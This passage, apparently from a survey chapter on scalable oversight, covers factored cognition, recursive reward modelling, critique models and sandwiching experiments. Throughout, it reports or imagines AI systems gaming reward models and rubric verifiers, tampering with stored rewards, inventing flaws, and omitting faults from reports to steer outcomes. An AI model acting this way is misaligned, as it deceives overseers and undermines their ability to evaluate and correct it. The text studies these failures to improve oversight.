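This helps only if hard questions can be split into parts that a person can handle. *Factored cognition* is the general idea that people or models can solve a complex intellectual task by dividing it into small tasks, each of which makes sense to someone who doesn't know the rest.

Christiano and colleagues rely on the weaker-sounding assumption that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Subquestions might cover how useful each design is, what it costs and what might go wrong. Cost then splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and maintenance splits into categories that someone can estimate from similar projects. A final copy of X can read all the subanswers and decide, and it should outperform a copy that hasn't seen them.

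This is convincing when the subanswers are mostly right. But a confident, wrong subanswer about maintenance costs could lead the last copy to a worse answer than its first impression.

Plenty of work divides well, as assembly lines show, but sceptics reply that amplification also needs the parts to divide, and their parts in turn, so a single piece that doesn't divide can hold up everything above it. A hundred people can do anything that one of them could do in a month, but this doesn't show that the work divides, because they could leave all of it to that one person. Training depends on small pieces because developers can collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' work far more easily than examples of ten years' work.

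A short proof shows where splitting a problem works poorly. If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares can't cover the remaining 62 squares. The proof takes one idea, which is that each domino covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

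H could split the question by where the first domino goes, then the second, and so on. Every step would be valid, but there are far too many arrangements to check. For mathematics, Vaniver suggested that Hugh ask for lemmas, smaller results that would complete the proof if they were true. This solves the problem immediately if Hugh asks whether every domino covers one square of each colour, but anyone who thinks to ask that already has the idea behind the proof.

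The tree could try to make up for the missing idea by having many copies of H test different candidates. H might ask for a list of everything that distinguishes one square from another, then have a separate copy test each item. Most people would list colour, and the copy that tried it would soon find the proof. This works because the list is short and the proof is easy to recognise. Hubinger worries that trees of people can't replicate flashes of insight, and hard mathematics presumably contains ideas that nobody would list.

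X might produce the idea itself, just as it might learn that the seven cards return to their places. But for the cards, X was trained on answers from a tree that already got them right by a slower method. On a question where the tree fails, X has no right answers to learn from and would have to generalise from easier questions.

When cousin_it asked what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years, but no one in it works for more than a day. In response, cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical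 day inside the tree would be like.

The 40,000-line code change is difficult for another reason. Suppose it has 1,000 functions of 40 lines each. If H asks whether the first half is safe and then whether the second half is, both helpers can truthfully say yes even though the whole change is unsafe, because the danger arises only when a function from one half is combined with a function from the other. Checking every pair would take 499,500 questions and would still miss a flaw involving three functions. Tracing untrusted input through the code is far more practical, but only because somebody has already decided what kind of danger to look for. A helper that describes one function also has to guess what will matter elsewhere. If it doesn't mention that the function skips a permission check when a field is blank, nobody above it will know to ask about it.

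*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar failure in an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. Asking each person where they would like to eat, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and reserving a table are all harmless steps. But if the agent reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before it looks for one they all like, the group ends up with unwanted bookings. The paper calls the hope that good parts will produce a good whole "part-to-complete generalization".

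Mai and colleagues think that having humans split tasks is hard to extend to complex ones, so they propose training a superhuman model, the planner, to do it. A model of roughly human ability solves each part and judges the result. The planner combines the parts, and a program checks whether the complete answer is correct. The planner's reward is the result of that check plus the sum of the judgements on the parts. The method therefore needs a program that can check the answer, which is usually missing for the tasks that motivate iterated amplification. As written, the reward also has a loophole, because a planner could raise the sum by adding easy parts. Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner may combine parts, keeping each part close to the limit of human ability, and having the human-level model judge a summary of the whole. They offer a roadmap without experiments, and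 say that researchers still need to measure how far good solutions to the parts produce a good complete answer.

### Experiments with people

Ought tested factored cognition by replacing X with people, so it could study the splitting without training anything. Ought (2018) describes two web applications. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking subquestions, within a budget. Many of the subquestions were of little use for testing whether splitting could work, so Ought gave those to "oracles", participants with full background information and an unlimited budget, and left the informative ones to everyone else. In Relay, people worked on a problem one after another, with a strict time limit and no obligation to split it.

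From September to November 2018, 103 programmers used Relay on 40 mathematical programming problems and solved four. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier players. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but the experiment totaled only 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems probably got too little time for a fair trial. The success rate is therefore less informative than one of the longer chains, which passed through 41 players without success, probably because of a one-line bug that none of them found in their ten minutes. Some players spent their whole turn reading. One recalled making the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that needed no understanding of the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

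Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test in which participants evaluated arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a tree of supporting subclaims, with short quotations from the review as evidence for each. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

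The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the claim could do no better than guess. With the fullest trees, and with settings chosen to keep false acceptances low, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. Trees without subclaims reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

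These figures overstate how well the method worked. Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: how to combine the judges' estimates and how high the result had to be. The same procedure gave 55% for the judges who had seen no evidence, whereas calling every claim false would have been right about half the time. With three other settings, the fullest trees scored 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

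With one middling choice of settings, the method wrongly accepted nine claims. In eight of these, judges failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China, when the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. The subclaims mentioned politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, and judges overlooked the missing link between them. The second expert could see that the link was missing but could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent. In other cases, the full review made the truth clear, but the relevant context was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters, and quotations were limited to about 200.

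Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, and letting people explain a gap in words seems likely to fix some of these errors. Scattered evidence is a deeper problem because, as with the code change, no single piece looks wrong. The judges also got no benefit from training, and the trees were at most two levels deep, so the experiment doesn't show how a large tree of practised people would do, though it does show that much can go wrong in a small tree, even on a one-page text.

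### Summarising books

Books are a better test of scale, because checking a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise short sections of fiction, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. At the higher levels they could work from the model's summaries of the parts, so they could judge a summary of a book quickly without reading the book.

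The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Another model that answered questions about books using only these summaries got competitive results on NarrativeQA, a standard test of this task. The low figure may partly reflect the limits of the summarising model, which later models have long surpassed. But splitting the books into parts may also have lowered the quality. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 20, and someone who summarises chapter 2 alone has no reason to keep it.

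This experiment is closer to real use than the 2018 tasks, since people supplied the judgements and no program could compute the right answer. However, it is a weaker test of splitting a task into parts, because dividing a book into consecutive sections requires no judgement about which questions to ask. The trained model must also still work through the sections and their summaries each time it is used, whereas X is supposed to learn to answer in one step. Wu and colleagues trained it partly on comparisons that people made with a model's help, which brings their method close to recursive reward modelling.

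## Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, a general method in which an overseer judges the results of a learner's work and helpers make those results easier to judge. Wu and colleagues later used a method of this kind when they had people judge summaries of whole books with the help of a model's summaries of the parts.

### The procedure

Leike and colleagues call the models agents and number them A₁, A₂ and so on. A₁ learns from the overseer's unaided feedback, as in RLHF. To train A₂, the overseer judges its work with A₁'s help, and from then on Aₖ₋₁ helps to evaluate Aₖ. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. If it is, the overseer can build up from work they can judge alone to work they need help to judge.

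One example in the proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. An unaided overseer would have to read each novel before scoring it. With assistance, the overseer scores it from helpers' reports, which summarise the plot and the characters' development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Each report covers one aspect and is far shorter than a novel, and Leike and colleagues think most educated people could write one.

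The helpers also learn by reward modelling, so somebody has to score their reports, which can be hard. For example, an overseer can't tell whether a plot summary is accurate without reading the novel. The overseer could train the helper on short stories and then trust it with longer books, or have another helper compare the summary with the text, chapter by chapter.

For the 40,000-line code change, the overseer might train three helpers on programs of a few hundred lines, which are small enough to check by hand:

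| Helper | What it reports | What the overseer scores when training it |
|---|---|---|
| Input tracer | Every path from a public function to sensitive data | Whether each path is real, and whether the report missed any |
| Permission checker | Every line that removes or skips a permission check | Whether the line really has that effect, and whether the report missed any |
| Test writer | Tests that make the program fail | Whether each failure is a genuine fault |

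The code-writing agent then produces two versions of the full change. The input tracer reports a path from a public upload form to the customer database in one version and no such path in the other. If the remaining reports are equally good for both, the overseer prefers the version without the path. After many choices like this, the reward model can score new versions, and the code-writing agent trains on the scores. The overseer never has to say how to close the path, so the agent might add a permission check or move the customer data somewhere no public function can reach.

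This depends on the input tracer working as well on 40,000 lines as it did on 400. If it misses a path in the larger program, the code-writing agent may earn a high score for unsafe code.

### Two assumptions

Leike and colleagues state their first assumption as "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They argue that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning can already learn vague concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat, from enough labelled examples. Their own evidence is mixed. They reproduce results from nine Atari games in which a reward model learned from people's preferences. Its rewards matched the real scores well in some games, including Beamrider and Q*bert, but poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. Unlike writing a good novel, these games have a definite score for the reward model to recover.

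The other assumption, which also underlies much of RLHF's appeal, is that evaluating an outcome often takes less labour or insight than producing one. Recursive reward modelling depends on this even more than RLHF does, because each helper's task is part of an evaluation. If evaluating an outcome were as hard as producing one, A₁ would need to be as capable as A₂, and the overseer would have no simpler task to start from.

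Yes-or-no questions are still an exception, though Leike and colleagues expect it to disappear once the user also wants an explanation. But a language model can fail badly as the evaluator when it has no correct answer to compare with. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using their own judgements as the reward. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning, which makes this an unusually hard test, but the problems were elementary. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be able to tell only whether an answer looks plausible.

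### More freedom for the learner

Amplification splits the task, whereas recursive reward modelling splits only the evaluation. Leike and colleagues illustrate amplification with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them, then combine the answers. A learner that imitates this reasoning will estimate the number in the same way. Under recursive reward modelling, the learner can use any method, even one the overseer has not thought of, such as adding up import records, and the helpers check the result and its explanation.

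Some systems combine the two approaches. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split a task, solve the parts and write the criteria for judging them. Training rewards the model for criteria that rank attempts in line with verified outcomes, so the method still needs some tasks with checkable results.

Reinforcement learning also relieves the overseer of deciding which of a thousand earlier actions led to a good result. The agent can then find actions that no human would have recommended, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which helped to win the game. It can also learn to exploit a bug in a simulator. Both look like surprising ways to earn a high reward, and the reward model has to distinguish between them.

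Hubinger compares the ideal limits of the two schemes. HCH is a tree made up only of people, but the tree for recursive reward modelling also has a model, trained to maximise a learned reward, between each person and the next. Hubinger finds it hard to picture clearly what such a tree would do and calls its alignment a very open question.

He does see advantages in capability. The tree can consider ideas no human would produce and learn long-term strategies that approval of individual answers would not reward. It also needs only feedback from people, not demonstrations. But he thinks both the unfamiliar ideas and the long-term strategies could be dangerous. If the models in the tree come to care about the final output, they might "jockey for control" of it. For example, a permission checker that preferred one version of the code could leave a fault out of its report on that version.

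Hubinger is undecided about how reward modelling affects inner alignment. It may be more likely than imitation to produce deceptive models, which would make oversight harder, but it may also produce models that are better at helping to inspect others. Leike and colleagues accept part of this tradeoff, saying that imitating expert reasoning aims at more interpretable and trustworthy systems but might not be economically competitive. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) say it is still too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or against methods that score each step of a model's reasoning.

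### Gaming the reward model

Because the learner is free to find any behaviour that scores well, it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues show this with an Atari agent trained on a reward model that no longer received feedback. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score collapsed. They call this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. Their main remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training, so that people can correct the reward model once the agent has found a loophole. They also suggest training other agents to search for loopholes in advance.

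(An agent could also tamper with the scoring process itself, for example by changing the stored reward. A more accurate reward model would not prevent that, but secure software might.)

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better evaluator helps. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, or list of criteria. A second model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit and counted how many of these new credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

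With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Many of the errors were simple. For example, the verifier would give credit for a criterion with two requirements when only one was met.

This result supports the general idea behind recursive reward modelling, because better evaluation greatly reduced the gaming. But the strong verifier, which agreed with the panel on 92% of judgements before training, still gave undeserved credit at the end of training. The experiment also used no human judges, and the language models in a panel can share blind spots.

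### Checking every aspect

Even with a perfect verifier, splitting up the evaluation can leave gaps. Leike and colleagues say that the split must be exhaustive, because the agent may optimise any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. In the novel example, none of the four helpers checks whether the plot is original, so an agent could copy the plot of a successful book and still get excellent reports on structure, characters and prose.

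The unchecked aspect often gets worse because the agent can improve the checked ones at its expense. Suppose the code-writing agent can find and fix faults more easily if the program keeps detailed logs. If no helper looks at what goes into the logs, the agent may record everything, including customers' passwords, because the reward favours better test results and doesn't penalise what is logged.

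Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem with their strong verifier. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifier preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The trained model met more of these criteria, and its answers became longer and contained more claims, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The study shows only a correlation between the kind of criteria and the decline, but an incentive to add claims is a plausible cause when few criteria penalise false ones.

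To remedy this, the 2018 proposal has one agent, A₂, propose how to split the evaluation and another, A₁, suggest what the split leaves out. Real-world results could also show whether a split was good, though they may come too late. An attacker could show the overseer a plagiarised plot that gets full marks, and the overseer would see at once what was missing, so the attacker wouldn't need to list every possible aspect of a novel.

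*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar method. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion in a rubric but still fail the task. For instance, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France asks only for the city's name, the attacker can name Paris and then place it in Asia. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, a repairer revises the rubric. The revision must lower the bad answer's score without damaging the useful criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a change.

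Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics written in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. A version of RubricArmor that looked for weaknesses without writing out bad answers scored 71.7%. This suggests that the critic in the 2018 proposal should produce examples as well as name missing aspects.

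No humans take part in this process, and the same language model serves as attacker, judge and repairer. The model can't add an aspect that it doesn't identify as important, and three failed attacks may only mean that the attacker missed the remaining loopholes. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training, in response to the learner's errors. This could catch a loophole that no attacker had anticipated, but only if something in the process identifies the new behaviour as an error.

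### Layers of trained evaluators

The closest recent parallel to the 2018 scheme is in the checking of mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict its score. At first, the reward depended on the score and the format but not on the flaws, so the verifier could earn full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it had invented the flaws. This is another case of the yes-or-no exception, because when there are only three possible scores, a correct one is little evidence of sound reasoning.

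Shao and colleagues then had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became a product of three terms:

reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

The meta-verifier supplied the last term. Average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so the increase may partly reflect the verifier learning to score well with it.

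The verifier's scores then trained a model to write proofs. The tasks get narrower at each level, as Leike and colleagues require. Writing a proof is harder than finding its flaws, which is harder than confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out. In the earlier rounds, people also labelled new proofs with the verifier's analyses in front of them, much like the helped overseer, and those labels trained the next verifier. Experts who marked the finished system's proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

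However, the human role differs from that in the 2018 proposal. The proof-writing model's reward came directly from the verifier, not from a person assisted by it. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labelling of new proofs. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. But experts could still check the proofs, so the result doesn't show how the layers would perform on work that experts can't judge.

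Other systems use one model for several layers. In Meta-Rewarding, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews, a model writes answers, judges them and compares its own judgements. Training improves both the writing and the judging. Many such methods still rely on human-written prompts or earlier training with human labels.

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed human labels from the reward. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a copy of the judge scores the judge's reasoning. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new parameters. When both the judge and its copy gave yes-or-no verdicts, the model learned to say yes more often. Its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but its accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy instead gave a score from 0 to 4, accuracy rose from 72% to 79% over the same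 period.

Even then, the improvement didn't last. In the main experiment, accuracy on difficult criteria rose from 60.8% to 73.7% by about step 130 and to 75.9% by step 200. But between those steps, accuracy on the full set of criteria fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below its initial 92.1%. The copy's scores had become less reliable while the judge seemed to be improving. Liu and colleagues could choose a good stopping point only because people had verified the correct judgements for 100 prompts.

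## Critique models and how well people judge with their help

A single critique is the smallest useful layer of recursion. One model answers a question, another points out a flaw in the answer, and a person decides whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. When the same model writes both the answer and the critique, researchers call this self-critique.

A critic reviewing the 40,000-line code change might report that a public upload function passes a file name to a function 20,000 lines away that reads the customer database without checking permissions. Reading the whole change takes 100 hours, but an overseer could read those two functions and the calls between them in perhaps ten minutes. Checking 60 such reports would take ten hours, which would be worthwhile even if only 15 of the flaws were real.

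This saving requires that judging the help be easier than judging the answer, an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They give the example that confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. Where this assumption holds, the overseer can check a flaw that the critic names. But if the critic reports nothing, the code may be safe or the critic may have missed a fault.

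### Training a critic

The simplest way to train a critic is by imitation. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries of one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and criticise model-written summaries. In one example, the summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. The researchers then trained a single language model on such examples to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw and predict whether a critique was valid. Because one model did every task, the critic had the same abilities as the writer it was criticising. Imitation gives a critic no incentive to mislead, but the critic is unlikely to write anything that none of its human teachers would have written.

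A critic that learns from rewards could go further, but the obvious reward, a point each time it persuades the overseer that an answer has a flaw, encourages it to invent flaws. If the answer is sound, the critic can earn points only by convincing the overseer of a false flaw, and the false flaws that take longest to check earn the most.

A penalty for false critiques helps only if the overseer can recognise them. Suppose the critic gains one point when the overseer believes it and loses c points otherwise. Reporting a flaw then has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being believed is above c/(1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 80%. That deters the critic from reporting most invented flaws, but also from reporting a real flaw that is hard to explain and that the overseer would accept only 70% of the time.

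McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, avoided part of this problem by planting the flaws. They paid programmers to insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and to describe the bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code along with their own description. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT, a new critic from the GPT-4 family.

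Someone who has planted a bug knows at least one thing a good critique has to mention, so they can tell when a fluent critique has missed it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good. But planting a bug doesn't help verify a critic's other claims, so a critique could name the planted bug and add two that don't exist. In mathematics, Shao and colleagues dealt with a similar incentive to invent flaws by having a second model grade the flaws that DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier reported.

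### What people find with a critic's help

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, with no time limit. In half of the cases, people saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. People found at least one flaw in 54% of the summaries written by the model without the critiques and in 78% with them. The average rating of these summaries was 5.6 out of 7 without the critiques and 4.9 with them.

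A longer list of critiques might only mean that people accepted bad ones. To check this, the researchers included summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. Still, people with help missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, and the largest increase overall was in minor complaints. The task was also fairly easy, since anyone could do it in about ten minutes by reading the text.

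The programming study used harder material. Its human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other programmers, who didn't know which critiques were model-written, preferred those to the human ones in 63% of cases where the bug had occurred naturally, and in more than 80% where someone had planted it. The planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, so 63% is probably the better guide to ordinary use. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the reviewers, which McAleese and colleagues attribute mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

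They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But the critic would be useful even if it only picked out answers worth checking again.

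False alarms were common. A long list of alleged bugs is more likely to include the real one, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more. To control this trade-off, CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ produces longer critiques, which list more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would give the best training signal. To find out, they would have to collect feedback and train a new model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

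Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but rarely added their own, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. In practice, they mostly filtered the critiques. Filtering is valuable because a false bug report can make a training label wrong, but it doesn't find bugs that the critic missed.

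Neither study trained a new model on the assisted verdicts to see whether it wrote better summaries or safer code. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that a critic's own biases could enter the labels and make training worse. At least one company now uses automated reviewers to check most code changes, but that doesn't show how many of the reviewers' findings are real.

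### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't name

A critic can also fail by leaving out something the model is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and comparing three ways of choosing between them:

- Pick one at random.
- Pick the one that the model itself rates as less likely to have a flaw.
- Have the model criticise both, let a person judge the critiques, and pick the answer with the less serious valid flaw.

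If the model's own ratings are better than its critiques for picking answers, the model can detect more than it can convey to a person. There was such a gap for the summaries, and it was about the same size in large and small models. There was also a gap for a logic puzzle that involved making a set of statements true together. For addition and reading comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the ratings.

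Because of this gap, a model might give the 40,000-line change a low score without being able to point to the dangerous pair of functions, and the overseer would have to decide whether to trust the score. But a gap doesn't always mean that the model has detected a particular flaw. For instance, it might give a summary a lower rating only because the style matches that of a writer whose summaries are often poor.

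Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that this trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques. A model trained to produce answers people can't fault might learn to make errors that are hard to put into words.

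### Critiques of critiques

An overseer who finds a critique hard to judge could ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tests whether each further level makes the judgement easier. In its procedure, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question, compares their reasoning and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two critiques of them, then also answers the question. A third-level critic reads all of this and two second-level critiques.

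In the first experiment, people did all the work. Thirty-two university graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. There were five tests of 64 questions each, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Test | One person's answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among five separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
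| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 |

Two of the tests went on to a third level, where accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics.

The vote is the fairer comparison, because a critique of critiques uses the work of five people: two who answer, two who criticise and one who judges the critiques. The critique of critiques beat the vote on every test, but by only one question out of 64 on the figure puzzles. In mathematics the margin was nearly nine percentage points, or about six questions. Criticism may have helped most there because a reader can check the steps of a mathematical argument. On the other tests, much of the improvement over a single answer may simply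 come from having more people think about the question.

People then judged AI models' work on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than people did. A small and a large version of Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques. On mathematics, people alone got 43.8% right and the large model got 63.3%. People who read the large model's answers got 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques got 70.3%.

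With a third level, however, accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of test and model, including mathematics with the large model, where it dropped to 65.6%. The paper compares people at each level with the model's work one level below, and people usually do better. By the stricter comparison with the model performing the same task, people did better in six of eight cases, mostly by a few questions. The researchers had also removed every question that a model always got wrong, so the results don't cover the questions on which an overseer would have the least chance of seeing a correct answer.

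When models criticised their own work with no person involved, most did no better at any level than with their first answers. On hard questions, one model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time after reading one right answer and one wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time after reading two wrong answers. These figures barely changed at the second and third levels. This suggests that the model mostly followed whatever the answers and critiques agreed on, so additional levels added little.

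### Whether a person with a helper beats both

Even if a model's help improves a person's judgement, the model might have judged better alone, in which case involving the person makes the training signal less accurate. Researchers test this with a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It requires a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. Non-experts try to get the model to perform well without consulting the experts or anything they have written, and the experts score the result only at the end.

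For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense. Doctors would then grade the advice. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can check their results. If a method works repeatedly in such tests, developers have some reason to trust it when no experts are available.

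Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and known answers replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take at least 15 minutes to read. Assisted participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model and as much as 36 points higher than they had on their own.

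This was an encouraging result from an early model and a very simple method, but the study was small. Five people did each task, with 100 questions each, and the reported results exclude one person per task who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). Excluding them fits the design, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it means each result depends on four people.

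*Confirmation bias* reanalysed these data and offers a less impressive explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than the person or the model alone, because each can answer questions that the other can't, but it requires no skill at catching the model's errors. It would also stop working once the model could answer every question that the person could.

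A new experiment in the same paper made this strategy harder to use. In it, 192 people answered two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants got 55% right before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options, a simple form of debate. This group was no more accurate overall, but did better on the questions the model got wrong.

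In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. A more capable model might be wrong more consistently, which would leave fewer contradictions to find.

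Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found an arrangement that did beat both. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It judged each of 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's answers to users 50 times. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that gave it as its confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time. Raters recruited online, with no special experience of fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several voted.

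The researchers then accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' vote otherwise. That left 280 sentences to the raters, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. When raters could see the evidence the checker had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the assisted raters worked later and some had done the task before. In a still later round, more practised raters reached 90.3% in the same arrangement without help.

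So people can improve on a checker that is better than they are overall, provided they work on the cases where it is weak and someone can identify those cases. Based on these figures, the checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which no rater would have seen under this arrangement. A model that was confidently wrong about the 40,000-line change would likewise never refer it to a person.

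### When help is no easier to judge than the answer

A second experiment in *Confirmation bias* comes close to directly testing whether checking an argument is easier than answering the question. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each one, they read GPT-4's argument for its answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, such as the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word.

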